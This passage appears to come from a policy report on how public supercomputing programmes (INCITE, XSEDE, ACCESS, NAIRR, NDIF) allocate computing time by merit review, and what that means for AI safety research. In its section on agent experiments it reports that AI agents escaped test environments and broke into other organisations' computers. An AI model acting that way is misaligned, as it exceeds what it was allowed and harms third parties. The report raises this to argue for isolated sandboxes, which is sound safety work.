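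CAIS now relies on Schmidt Sciences to choose which new researchers can apply, much as XSEDE relied on funding agencies to judge the science. Unlike XSEDE, it currently doesn't accept new outside applicants who lack a grant. If Schmidt Sciences rejects a project, the team loses its chance to use the cluster as well as the funding.

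## Whether review picks the right projects

CAIS and XSEDE both let another organisation's reviewers decide which science deserves support. This is sensible only if those reviewers choose well. Researchers have looked for evidence in what the winners of computing time later published, and in experiments where separate panels judged the same work. The publication records are impressive, but they are weak evidence that the reviewers chose well. The experiments are more informative, and reviewers in them disagreed a good deal.

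### Citations to XSEDE papers

*Evaluating the Scientific Impact of XSEDE* (Wang, von Laszewski and colleagues, 2018) compared a database of nearly 57 million publications with 15,042 of the papers that scientists had produced using XSEDE or its predecessor, TeraGrid, between 2005 and 2016. It found that the XSEDE papers had 4.3 times as many citations as the average.

That figure overstates the difference. In physics and chemistry, the two largest fields, the ratios were 2.9 and 2.3. The overall ratio is higher partly because it compares physicists and chemists with everybody else, including historians and artists, whose papers get few citations.

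A stricter test compared 5,078 XSEDE papers with 356,464 others from the same journal issues. The XSEDE papers were still cited more, with a median of 12 citations and an average of 28, compared with 5 and 15 for the others. Some of the XSEDE papers' lead over the wider field probably came from appearing in better journals.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of XSEDE's Scientific Impact using Semantic Scholar Data* (Wang, von Laszewski and Fox, 2021) repeated the exercise with 12,461 papers and got similar results. In computer science, for example, 17.9 percent of XSEDE papers were among the most-cited 5 percent in the field. *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025) calls this line of work intriguing but finds "significant shortcomings", especially in data availability and how easily others could replicate the analysis.

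Both studies also relied mainly on papers that users had reported to XSEDE, which may leave out some less successful ones. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) avoids this problem by searching for papers that acknowledge using a supercomputer. It identifies 239,298 of them, but a more complete list does not show why the papers were successful.

*How and where the TeraGrid supercomputing infrastructure benefits science* (Bollen, Fox and Singhal, 2011) found that scientists with larger TeraGrid allocations tended to have more citations and a higher h-index. (A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) Scientists build up an h-index over a career, so a high one may be the reason they won large allocations rather than a result of using them.

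*Peer comparison of XSEDE and NCAR publication data* (2015) concludes from higher citation counts that XSEDE and the computers of the National Center for Atmospheric Research "exert a strong positive impact" on research. That may well be true, but the citation counts would look much the same if reviewers had simply given computing time to already successful scientists.

### XSEDE's return on investment

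Economic estimates avoid some of the problems with citations, but they measure the value of the services rather than whether review picked the right projects. Indiana University led a study that compared the cost of XSEDE with the cost of buying the same services elsewhere. From 2015 to 2019, each dollar spent on XSEDE provided services that would have cost an average of $1.46 elsewhere. XSEDE itself began paying for the study in 2019.

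This is a reasonable argument for sharing services nationally, but it is not evidence for merit review, because the ratio would be almost the same if XSEDE had provided the same services to randomly chosen applicants.

A broader estimate compares about $300 million of federal spending on XSEDE from 2016 to 2022 with the value of the end products researchers created, estimated at between $4.7 billion and $22.7 billion. XSEDE shares the credit for most of these products with universities, funders and the researchers themselves. To cover its cost, it would need about 6 percent of the credit for the products' value on the low estimate, and a little over 1 percent on the high one. Those shares seem modest, but nobody can observe the true share, and the calculation still does not compare the chosen projects with the rejected ones.

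### PRACE's search for a measure of impact

In *Initial Impact Assessment of the Research Infrastructure*, an early study for PRACE, Merida-Campos and Dias (2011) found that most of the similar organisations they examined relied on success stories to judge their impact. They recommended that PRACE's managers track 6 to 12 indicators, along with case studies and regular outside reviews of the organisation.

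They assumed that PRACE's way of working would lead to good research. Their plan had a gap because they proposed to measure at first only whether PRACE was working that way, leaving the assumption to be checked in a second step.

Ten years later, PRACE was still measuring mostly its own operations. Segers, a member of PRACE's board, acknowledged in a 2021 presentation, *Impact in the Digital Domain*, that PRACE's indicators were "not a direct measurement of impact". PRACE had chosen them after it began operating, and its older records were badly organised for the purpose. Users also did not always credit PRACE in their papers.

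He described scientific impact as the product of eight factors, including computing power, the quality of the research and "allocation efficiency". None of his indicators measures allocation efficiency separately, so a faster computer or better applicants could improve PRACE's results even if its reviewers chose no better than before.

According to PRACE, an average of 73 percent of its users had European, national or international funding as well as computing time, so their papers are partly the result of those grants.

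### What the hours added

All these studies have the same weakness, which is that review favours strong teams, and strong teams publish good papers with or without a particular award. To judge a programme, one would need to know what both the winners and the rejected applicants would have done if the decision had gone the other way.

Suppose one team would publish ten good papers with an award of computer time and nine without it, because it has access to another machine. A second team would publish four with the award and none without it. Reviewers who look at track records would choose the first team, and its ten papers would look like a success. But the award would have added only one paper, while giving it to the second team would have added four.

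Comparing projects just above and just below the award line would give a better answer. If the line falls between the 75th and 76th projects, those two and their neighbours are probably of similar quality. A large difference in what the two groups later publish would then be mostly due to the computing time.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, made this kind of comparison for grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They found that winning a grant led to only about one more publication over the next five years, a 7 percent increase. Many unsuccessful applicants probably found money elsewhere. Computing time on a machine like Frontier is harder to replace, so it might make more difference to a project that needs it.

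PRACE could have provided the data for a similar study, since it rejected many projects that were above its threshold for scientific excellence. Taking ten projects on each side of the cutoff for awards in each of its 24 calls would give a sample of 480 projects. A study of INCITE would also need to combine several rounds, and outsiders could not do it without INCITE's help because INCITE keeps its rankings private.

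XSEDE's cuts also meant that two projects with the same recommendation could receive different numbers of hours. Comparing such projects could show how much extra hours help teams that have already won some, but not whether reviewers picked the right teams.

UKRI's partial lottery for AIRR may be the best opportunity, because only chance separates the winners from the losers among the middle-tier proposals. UKRI could follow both groups for a few years and compare their results. This would cost very little, although a single call might involve too few projects to give a clear answer.

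### How often separate panels agree

*Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (Cole, Cole and Simon, 1981) describes an early experiment in which new reviewers assessed 150 proposals that the NSF had already judged. The NSF had funded half of them. The new reviewers would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, compared with an expected half for coin tosses.

Pier and colleagues (2018) found much less agreement in *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*. They asked 43 reviewers to judge 25 applications in a close imitation of the NIH's process. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were, on average, no more alike than scores for two different applications. However, the NIH had eventually funded all 25, so none were really weak. The study is therefore much better evidence of how reviewers choose among good proposals than of how well they reject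 bad ones.

The largest experiments on review come from machine learning, where many AI safety researchers publish. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 (25.9 percent). Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 37.5 percent.

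NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was much larger. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports a disagreement rate of 23.0 percent and an acceptance rate of 22.7 percent. The conference's growth had apparently not made the review process worse.

The disagreement rate of 23 percent looks low because most submissions are rejected by both committees. The table converts the 2021 rates into results for 1,000 papers, assuming each committee accepts 227.

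| Result | 2021 rates | Random decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accept | 112 | 52 |
| Only one committee accepts | 230 | 351 |
| Both committees reject | 658 | 597 |

A paper that one committee accepted had only about a 49 percent chance of being accepted by the other. A rejected paper had an 85 percent chance of being rejected again. Some of the agreement on rejections comes from the low acceptance rate, since a committee choosing papers at random would still reject 77 percent of those the other rejected.

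### Rejecting weak work and ranking good work

Defenders of review can reply that its main job is to keep out bad research, and that it does this fairly well. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), which follows the papers from NeurIPS 2014 for seven years, supports them. It finds that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying the best ones. Among rejected papers, those with higher scores later received more citations, but among accepted papers, scores had no relation to later citations.

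The evidence on grants is less clear. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH had funded and found that a score one standard deviation worse went with 15 percent fewer citations, even after adjusting for the applicant's earlier record. This suggests that reviewers recognise something beyond reputation. *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the data for only the applications that had scored in the best fifth, and found that the scores predicted very little among them.

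These findings are compatible, because reviewers can be reliable about large differences in quality and still do little better than chance on small ones. Suppose that half of the variation in scores comes from real differences in quality and half from the choice of reviewers, and that both follow a bell curve. A proposal that is better than another by two standard deviations of quality then gets the higher score 92 percent of the time, but one that is better by half a standard deviation does so only 64 percent of the time.

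Most proposals near an award line differ only slightly in quality. INCITE had far more meritorious proposals than awards in 2026, so different panels would probably have chosen noticeably different winners. A funder that moved a few AI safety projects from just below the line to just above it would therefore lose little in expected quality. It would lose more if it reached far down the list to fill a quota.

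None of these experiments used proposals for computing time. Reviewers may agree more about whether software runs efficiently than about the likely impact of the science, because they can check efficiency against measurements. If so, XSEDE's decisions on funded projects were probably more consistent than INCITE's rankings. Proposals are also harder to judge than finished papers because they have no results yet.

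### Partial lotteries

If reviewers cannot separate the proposals near the funding line, a funder can choose among them by lottery, as the Swiss National Science Foundation has done for close decisions since 2021. Heyard and colleagues (2022) describe a method for this in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*. A statistical model estimates each proposal's rank and the uncertainty around it. Proposals clearly above the line are funded, those clearly below it are rejected, and those whose range of likely ranks crosses the line can go to a lottery.

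UKRI's simpler version for AIRR relies on reviewers to sort proposals into three tiers. The Swiss method has the advantage that its lottery includes more proposals when reviewers disagree and few when they agree.

Applicants seem to accept lotteries for some kinds of grant. The Health Research Council of New Zealand was one of the first funders to use one, for small grants that support unusual ideas. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed its applicants for *The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding* and found that 63 percent favoured a lottery for these grants and 25 percent opposed it. For other kinds of grant, 40 percent were in favour and 37 percent against. Applicants who had won were more enthusiastic than those who had lost.

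It is much less clear whether lotteries lead to better research, because the evidence so far is mainly about fairness, workload and who applies. In principle, a lottery among proposals that reviewers cannot tell apart should produce research of about the same quality as a panel's choice, with less arguing and less room for favouritism. Applicants still have to write proposals, and AIRR's applicants also had to review one another's.

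A lottery is also a poor way to promote a subject. If a tenth of the proposals in the draw are about AI safety, they will win a tenth of the places on average. A funder that wanted more AI safety projects would have to give those proposals better odds or hold a separate draw for them.

### Small awards and light checks

Another option is to make many small awards without ranking them, as ACCESS does in its lower tiers. Fortin and Currie (2013) provide some support for this in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, which found that Canadian researchers with larger grants had more impact, but less per dollar. The same money might therefore have achieved more if the funder had spread it among more people.

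The case for many small awards applies only partly to computing. Such awards would suit teams that test existing models, but they cannot replace the one large award that a long training run needs.

Light checks also save less money than one might expect. XSEDE's meetings cost about $215 to $250 per request discussed, not counting the reviewers' unpaid time. For an INCITE award worth several million dollars, even a small improvement in the choice of projects would pay for a careful review. For an award of a few thousand GPU-hours, the delay and paperwork probably do more harm than an occasional bad project.

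### Managers with discretion

Funders can also let one knowledgeable person choose. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2018) studied this at ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy technology. ARPA-E's programme directors read outside reviews but do not have to follow the average score. They tended to choose proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was very impressed.

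A panel that averages its scores would usually reject proposals that divide reviewers. If reviewers give one project scores of 5, 5 and 1 out of 5, and another 4, 4 and 4, the second wins with an average of 4 against 3.7. A director might prefer the first because two experts think it is outstanding. Giving a director that discretion could help a young field in which experts disagree about what is important, but it depends heavily on having a good director.

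Astronomy offers some evidence on results, since observatories award telescope time much as supercomputer time is awarded. Panels allocate scarce hours, and some are held back for the director to award. According to *ALMA publication statistics* (2026), papers that use data from the director's discretionary time at ALMA, a large array of radio telescopes in Chile, receive more citations than ALMA papers overall, both at first and in the long run.

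The directors may have chosen well, but they probably had more exciting targets to choose from. Discretionary time is useful for sudden events, such as exploding stars, and many astronomers will want to read about these no matter who approved the observations. A fairer test would compare the directors' choices with the urgent requests they turned down.

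## Practical obstacles for AI safety research

Careful review helps only if the winners can do their research on the machines they are given. The older programmes developed around physicists, chemists and climate scientists, who tune a simulation for years, run it on many nodes and publish the results. AI safety researchers often work differently, and the programmes suit some of them poorly.

### Large machines and small experiments

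INCITE looks for projects that use a large fraction of its machines, and computing centres have built the same preference into their queues. In 2019, Oak Ridge National Laboratory had a mandate to devote much of its Summit supercomputer to jobs that filled at least a fifth of it. A job on 2,765 or more nodes could run for 24 hours, and it joined the queue as if it had already waited 15 days. A job on 45 nodes or fewer had to finish within two hours and got no such bonus. The Center for AI Safety's scheduler instead puts jobs that need many GPUs last.

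Much safety research needs only a few nodes, even with a very large model. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Isambard-AI's GPUs have about 96 gigabytes each, judging by the totals in a talk by Alam (2025), *Status of UK AI Supercomputing*, so nine of them can hold the model. Using nine GPUs takes three of the machine's more than 1,300 nodes.

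A two-hour limit is a nuisance for such work, but OLCF has let users apply for longer runs. The queue is a bigger problem because researchers who study a model's behaviour look at a result, change the question and try again, perhaps ten times a day. If every run waits a day in the queue, one day's work takes two weeks.

Teams that retrain large models have much less trouble, because they can fill hundreds of nodes for days.

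### One project in GPU-hours and in dollars

Suppose a university team wants to study 20 kinds of bad behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, such as flattering users or hiding mistakes. It plans to do this in three ways:

- **Questions.** The team asks 3,200 questions about each behaviour, ten times each. That makes 640,000 queries, each with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output.
- **Agent tasks.** The model attempts 10,000 longer tasks with software tools. It reads 500,000 tokens and writes 50,000 in each attempt.
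- **Internal tracing.** The team copies internal values from the model's run on one question into its run on another, to find out which parts of the model change the answer. This method is called activation patching. The team tries it at 480 places in the model, on all 3,200 questions for each behaviour.

The table gives rough costs. The dollar figures use the prices listed in LLM Gateway's *Llama 3.1 405B Instruct*, which start at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens.

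| Part of the project | On the team's own allocation | Bought as queries |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,400 GPU-hours | $1,280 |
| Agent tasks | 12,400 GPU-hours | $6,500 |
| Internal tracing | 18,100 GPU-hours | Not available |

The calculation for the questions and agent tasks assumes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and 100 trillion useful operations per second on each GPU, about a tenth of the top speed of an Nvidia H100.

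The tracing estimate starts from a measurement in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024). One patch on a batch of 32 examples took 0.335 seconds with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on a node with four H100s. The project needs 960,000 such patches, which would take 89 hours, or 357 GPU-hours if all four GPUs are charged to the project. The larger model has about 50 times as many parameters, so the estimate for it is about 50 times as high. Splitting the model across several nodes would probably raise that estimate further.

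The whole project comes to about 32,000 GPU-hours. On Frontier, which has four GPUs per node, that is 8,000 node-hours, less than 2 percent of the smallest award INCITE expects to make. OLCF's *Frontier User Guide* counts eight GPUs per node, because software treats each card as two, so applicants should state which count they use.

In Britain, the project is too big for AIRR's Gateway route and too small for its open access call. ACCESS would suit it better. At a hypothetical rate of 60 credits per GPU-hour, the project would need 1.9 million credits, which would put it in the Accelerate tier, which requires a three-page application.

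The questions and agent tasks together cost less than $8,000, according to the dollar column, so a small cash grant would cover them and may be simpler than applying for supercomputer time. Newer commercial models may cost several times as much, but the team could still start the same afternoon. GPU time is most useful for the internal tracing, which nobody sells by the query.

### Queries on public machines

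Some public computing centres have begun to offer queries to hosted models as well as hours of computing time. Running a model as a service is awkward on a supercomputer because its login and scheduling systems are designed for separate jobs from known users. *FIRST* (2025) describes software that addresses this problem, and Argonne has used it to build the ALCF Inference Service, announced in May 2026 (Collins, *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science*).

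Researchers send requests to a model already running on Argonne's AI inference service, much as they would with a commercial provider. According to Globus' *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne*, the service covers roughly 35 open models and keeps about ten loaded. Requests for the others go into a queue. The service runs mainly on two smaller Argonne systems, and Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) reports that it will also use Aurora.

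Researchers on one early project sent more than 50,000 requests to 15 models and finished about 40 percent sooner than if they had set up each model by hand, according to ALCF. A safety team could use the service in the same way to compare how often different models give harmful answers. The team would also know that the models had not changed during the study, whereas companies can change theirs without notice.

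However, the service is meant for science, and most of the users ALCF describes work at Argonne or other Department of Energy laboratories. Universities can also use the National Research Platform, which the NSF supports. UW–Madison's *National Research Platform (NRP)* describes free queries to open models for researchers at institutions that belong to InCommon, a shared login system for American universities.

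### Models that only their owners can run

None of these services includes the strongest commercial models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private, so a team cannot run them on a public machine, however many hours it is awarded. Outside researchers can send these models questions and read the answers, and the NAIRR Pilot has offered some researchers free access to do so. But they cannot record what happens inside the models or retrain them freely.

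Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, argue that outsiders' lack of access to the internals of closed models is holding back American research on how models work. They have an interest in the matter, since Bau directs a service that provides this kind of access. But it is hard to see how outsiders could study the internal workings of a closed model without some such access.

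Open models are a partial substitute for closed ones. Companies build both in broadly similar ways, so a method that detects deception in an open model may also work in a closed one, though only the closed model's owner can check whether it does.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Bau directs, gives researchers access to the internals of a large open model without allocating them computer time. Northeastern University in Boston develops it with a $9 million grant from the NSF. It runs on Delta, the Illinois machine that many of the NAIRR Pilot's first winners used.

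On an ordinary supercomputer, each team receives nodes for its own use, loads its own copy of the model and keeps it running. NDIF instead loads one copy that many researchers share. An experiment goes through these steps:

1. The researcher writes a short program with NNsight, an extension of PyTorch, the most common software for AI research. The program specifies which internal values to record or change.
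2. NNsight converts the program into a compact description called an intervention graph, and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF carries out the instructions while the model processes the researcher's text.
4. The researcher gets back only the values they asked to keep.

NDIF applies each user's changes only during that user's experiment, so they do not affect anyone else. An experiment can last a fraction of a second, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Researchers can develop a method with a small model on their own computer, then run nearly the same code on a large model.

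Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a dedicated supercomputer node, using models of up to 66 billion parameters. Loading time grew almost in proportion to model size on the dedicated node but was negligible on NDIF. Sending an experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, so patching was faster on NDIF for models of 3 billion parameters or more. They were testing their own system, and its advantage would shrink if many people sent experiments at once.

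Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internal workings of models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25 percent. Much stronger open models were available by then. They attribute part of the gap to engineering difficulties, though some researchers probably chose small models because new methods are easier to develop on them.

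NDIF's *Get Started* says that researchers get access by signing up for a free key. They do not have to predict their hours or measure how their software scales, and no committee cuts their request. In effect, one merit-reviewed NSF award supports many projects that are too small to be reviewed individually. INCITE discourages proposals that bundle separate projects, but a shared service gives such projects a common technical purpose. The grant is worth only a few average INCITE awards, although the service costs more than that if the grant does not cover its time on Delta.

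NDIF is also limited, since the largest model in its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024. Users can request other open models, including copies saved at different stages of training, which help show when a behaviour first appeared.

Sharing also works best for small experiments. The internal tracing in the worked example would occupy nine GPUs for about 12 weeks, which is a lot for a free service to provide. The team could use NDIF to find which of the 480 places matter, then apply for an ordinary allocation to study those thoroughly.

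### New models during the wait for an award

A team that applied to INCITE by the 15 June 2026 deadline was competing for computer time in 2027, so it cannot start work before January. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Both models came out within 100 days of the deadline and more than three months before the team could start.

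INCITE's winners could not have run either model on Frontier. But a project designed in June to explain the behaviour of the best AI systems may be studying an older generation by the time it starts. Alam credits Christopher Woods with a similar warning that other researchers can overtake a project while its team waits for a supercomputer. The managers of Isambard-AI wanted researchers to get from an idea to access in days or weeks.

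The table shows how long a team would have waited if somebody had published the weights of an important new model on 3 September 2026. It assumes that the programmes keep to their recent calendars.

| Route | Next chance to apply | Likely access |
|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| ALCC | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| EuroHPC Extreme Scale | October 2026 | Spring 2027 |
| ACCESS Explore or Discover | Same day | Mid-September 2026 |
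| EuroHPC AI Fast Lane (companies only) | Same day | About 9 September 2026 |

The fast routes offer much less computing time. AI Fast Lane provides at most 50,000 GPU-hours, which is enough for the worked example but not for training a large model. A team with a big project can therefore test a new model within weeks but may need a year or more to retrain it on a public machine.

The delay is most likely to spoil projects that measure how a particular model behaves. A method for tracing a model's internal calculations may still work on next year's models, and a theory of why training produces deception should not depend on one product.

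Applicants can reduce the risk by requesting hours for a method and a model size rather than for a specific model. The milestones in an INCITE proposal could refer to the best open model of about 400 billion parameters available in January, and the team could measure performance on an older model of that size. Reviewers might find this vague, but programme managers could reassure them by asking the team to confirm its choice of model shortly before the award begins.

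### Findings that could help attackers

Public computing programmes expect researchers to publish. An old edition of OLCF's policies required Oak Ridge's users to promise their "best efforts" to publish in an open journal or at a conference, and OLCF's newer guide still has a section on the intent to publish. The NAIRR Pilot's first call was stricter and required all results to be open. The pilot also promised to post the title and abstract of every winning project online.

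Safety researchers publish most of their work, including methods for bypassing the safeguards of popular models. Publishing is a problem only when a result would help attackers more than defenders. For example, a team might find a short piece of text that makes every major chatbot explain how to build a weapon.

Software security researchers have long reported faults privately to the company responsible, given it time to fix them, often 90 days, and then published. A rule that asks researchers to make their best efforts to publish allows such a delay, but a rule that all results must be open may not. A programme for AI safety could write the delay into its terms and allow researchers to leave out the working attack. Both changes would have only small drawbacks, and the public would still learn what the team had found.

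Other rules limit the experiments themselves. Besides the ban on weapons information, OLCF's policies forbid users to introduce or use malicious software, such as viruses. A team that tests whether a model can write a working virus could easily break this rule. OLCF considers requests for exemptions and holds a weekly meeting for special requests, but those it lists are mostly for needs such as more storage and longer runs, so a request to handle viruses would be unusual.

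### Private weights on shared computers

A company that lent its weights to an outside team would worry about who else could read them. Under OLCF's policies, users could expect no privacy. Employees and authorised vendor staff with full administrator rights could read all data on the systems and log in as other users. The centre could also pass information to investigators without telling the user. These terms are normal for a government research computer and suit a team whose data will become public anyway, but they are much harder to accept for a company whose weights are among its most valuable property.

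Public centres can provide stronger protection when they have a reason to. OLCF has separate rules for projects that handle medical records or information under US arms-export controls, and these rules may be what allows the project on veterans' health records to use its data. A centre could adapt them to protect a company's private model weights, but it would have to persuade the company that the protection was strong enough.

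It may be easier to leave the weights with the company that holds them. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes NNsight as a way to study a large model "without taking custody of the weights". The company would run the model on its own computers, and outside researchers would send their experiments to it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that Anthropic already had a tool called Garçon that let its own staff examine large models remotely, and they consider it technically feasible for companies to offer outsiders access through NNsight.

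The company would still need to limit what researchers could take away, because enough internal values might reveal something about the weights. It would also control its own critics' access. A public funder could help by paying for the computing and by having independent experts choose the researchers.

### Agents that might leave the test

Experiments with AI agents carry a different risk, because an agent can take actions as well as produce text. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. A national supercomputer is a poor place to repeat such a test, because hundreds of teams keep their data on it and it has fast connections to other research centres.

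The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) wrote its rules with human users in mind. The rules forbid people to bypass access controls and make users accountable for their actions. It is unclear how the centre would treat a researcher whose agent bypassed a control without being told to. The penalties include loss of access, which might deter a careful team from running agents there.

In a safer design, the supercomputer runs only the model and returns text, while the agent's tools run on a small, isolated computer elsewhere. Staff can watch that computer and cut its connections, and the agent's commands never run on the public supercomputer. The isolated computer can be cheap because most of the computing goes into running the model. A government body such as the AI Security Institute could keep the most dangerous tests on its own secure systems.

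### Institutions, grants and engineers

Every institution on a winning INCITE proposal must sign a user agreement before its researchers get access. The programme tells applicants to have someone ready who has the authority to sign, usually a lawyer or contracts specialist. If an institution takes too long, the team may lose the award. A university has an office for this, but a nonprofit with four employees may not, and an independent researcher has no institution that could sign.

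Other routes have their own conditions:

| Route | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| NAIRR Pilot, first call | To be based in the US, and to give the citizenship of team members who need accounts |
| ACCESS | An eligible US institution |
| NDIF | A US affiliation or a collaborator who has one |
| National Research Platform | An institution that belongs to InCommon |
| Center for AI Safety's cluster | A Schmidt Sciences grant for AI safety, for new outside applicants |

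Some of these conditions exist for good reasons, since an institution can vouch for its staff and deal with misuse. But they also exclude capable people, because some AI safety researchers work outside universities.

Working with an established researcher is often the simplest way to get access to compute. At the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the leader of an approved project can initially add up to four collaborators, who get the same queue priority. CAIS also gives limited access to some early-career researchers and people in training programmes. NDIF lets foreign researchers take part through an American collaborator, and anyone can use its NNsight software on their own hardware.

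This route depends on knowing the right people. A funder could offer a more open one by paying a nonprofit to act as host. The nonprofit would sign the agreements, check identities and take responsibility for a group of independent researchers, so the computing centre would deal with only one organisation.

Small teams also lack engineers. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of GPU memory, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, so somebody has to split it across many GPUs and make the research code work on them. Teams still have paperwork to do after they win an award. Under OLCF's policies, the centre stopped a project's jobs if its quarterly report was a month late.

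INCITE's staff specialists help a team only after it has written a winning proposal with convincing performance data. A safety programme could offer this help earlier by lending an engineer for a few weeks before the proposal deadline. NDIF's web application, Workbench, lets researchers who do not write code run experiments from a browser.

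## Judging the merit of AI safety proposals

A safety team that can run its experiments on a public machine still has to persuade reviewers that the experiments are worth the hours. The argument for using merit review to decide this rests on four premises:

1. Competent reviewers exist, and they agree well enough about what good work is.
2. Enough of them have no stake in the outcome.
3. Good science on the theme of AI safety makes AI systems safer.
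4. Reviewers can foresee a project's harm as well as its benefit.

Each premise holds for some safety proposals much better than for others.

### Where safety researchers agree and disagree

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant how far solving an area's main problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, and tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The experts rated only the areas they knew.

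The experts agreed more closely about some areas than others. The nine who rated the monitoring of AI agents gave it an average importance of 4.67, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The seven who rated feature and circuit analysis, which traces a model's behaviour to parts of its network, gave it an average of 3.43, with a standard deviation of about 1.7.

If INCITE drew a proposal's three reviewers at random from a large pool with the same spread of opinion, their average score would typically differ from the pool's average by about 0.4 points for agent monitoring and one point for circuit analysis. On a five-point scale, a one-point error could easily decide whether a project wins time.

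The areas with the most agreement all concerned evaluation, monitoring or detection. Disagreement was greatest about safeguards, such as AI architectures whose behaviour people can verify. Reviewers would therefore probably agree more on proposals to measure a danger than on proposals to remove it.

These results come from a small group, since only about a tenth of the invited researchers took part. Twenty-nine of the areas, including every one on fairness, privacy, accountability and ethics, had too few ratings to analyse. The NAIRR Pilot's 2024 theme included both bias and privacy.

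Some disputes are about whether a whole line of work counts as safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safetywashing* that many methods for scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check) are really ways of making models more capable. But nine of the experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues gave one such method, iterated distillation and amplification, an average importance of 4. Two competent reviewers could therefore give the same proposal opposite scores.

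Opinions of a research method can also change quickly. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a Google DeepMind report on negative results from sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into simpler features. The team made them a lower priority. Reviewers might have received a proposal to improve these tools much more warmly a year earlier.

People who work on the most extreme risks disagree about priorities too. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the danger of AI systems seizing control, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

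The summit probably understated the disagreement. One commenter estimated that the people invited represented about 30 percent of thinking on the subject.

General AI researchers could fill some places on a panel. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But many did not know specific safety concepts, so they might be unable to tell whether a proposal on deceptive AI was original, even if they took it seriously.

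Disagreement about whether a research question is important matters less for XSEDE's style of review than for INCITE's, because reviewers can still agree that an experiment suits its question.

### Conflicts of interest in a small field

XSEDE did not let reviewers judge requests from their own employer or from an institution where they were seeking a job. They also could not judge requests from people they had done research and published with in the past four years, or from anyone who had been their thesis adviser or student in the past ten. Financial interests could also count as conflicts. Reviewers with a conflict could not read the request and had to leave the room during the discussion.

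Many safety papers have a long list of authors, so the rule on collaborators would exclude many potential reviewers. *Safetywashing* has 12 authors, and under XSEDE's rule none of them could review a proposal from any of the others until mid-2028. If one of them applied from the University of California, Berkeley, everyone else employed there would also be excluded.

The conflict-of-interest rules are harder to apply to people who work for AI companies. Suppose an OpenAI researcher reviews a university's plan to look for faults in an OpenAI model. The employment rule does not apply, because the researcher and the applicants have different employers. But the researcher may own shares in OpenAI, and XSEDE would probably have treated that as a financial conflict. The researcher would have a motive to reject the plan, while a reviewer from a rival company would have a motive to approve it.

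XSEDE's rule about job-seeking also covers only the applicant's institution, so it would miss a young researcher who hopes to work for the company whose model is under study. Such hopes may be common, since one respondent to the summit survey said that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for AI companies.

It is hard to say how many potential reviewers have such ties. More than a quarter of the experts who described their jobs to O'Brien and colleagues worked in industrial research. That figure does not include academics who receive grants or free access to models from AI companies.

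A compute reserve for AI safety would also create a shortage of reviewers, because many of the best would want to apply. XSEDE kept reviewers out of any meeting scheduled to discuss their own request. They could apply in one quarter and review in another, which is impossible in an annual competition.

Suppose there are 60 qualified reviewers. Forty of them, all from outside AI companies, submit one proposal each, and eight of the other 20 work for AI companies. If the funder excludes the applicants and those eight, 12 reviewers remain. With three reviews for each proposal, they must write 120 reviews, or ten each. That is already XSEDE's limit, so none of them could take on a proposal that another reviewer has to decline because a co-author submitted it.

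Two rounds of 20 proposals would be much easier. The 20 people not applying in a given round could join the 12 other reviewers, and each of the 32 would write about two reviews.

Excluding everyone with company ties would also lose people who know a great deal about the newest models. A funder could let them answer factual questions without giving scores, as XSEDE did with computing centre staff who attended its meetings.

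### Safety benchmarks that track capability

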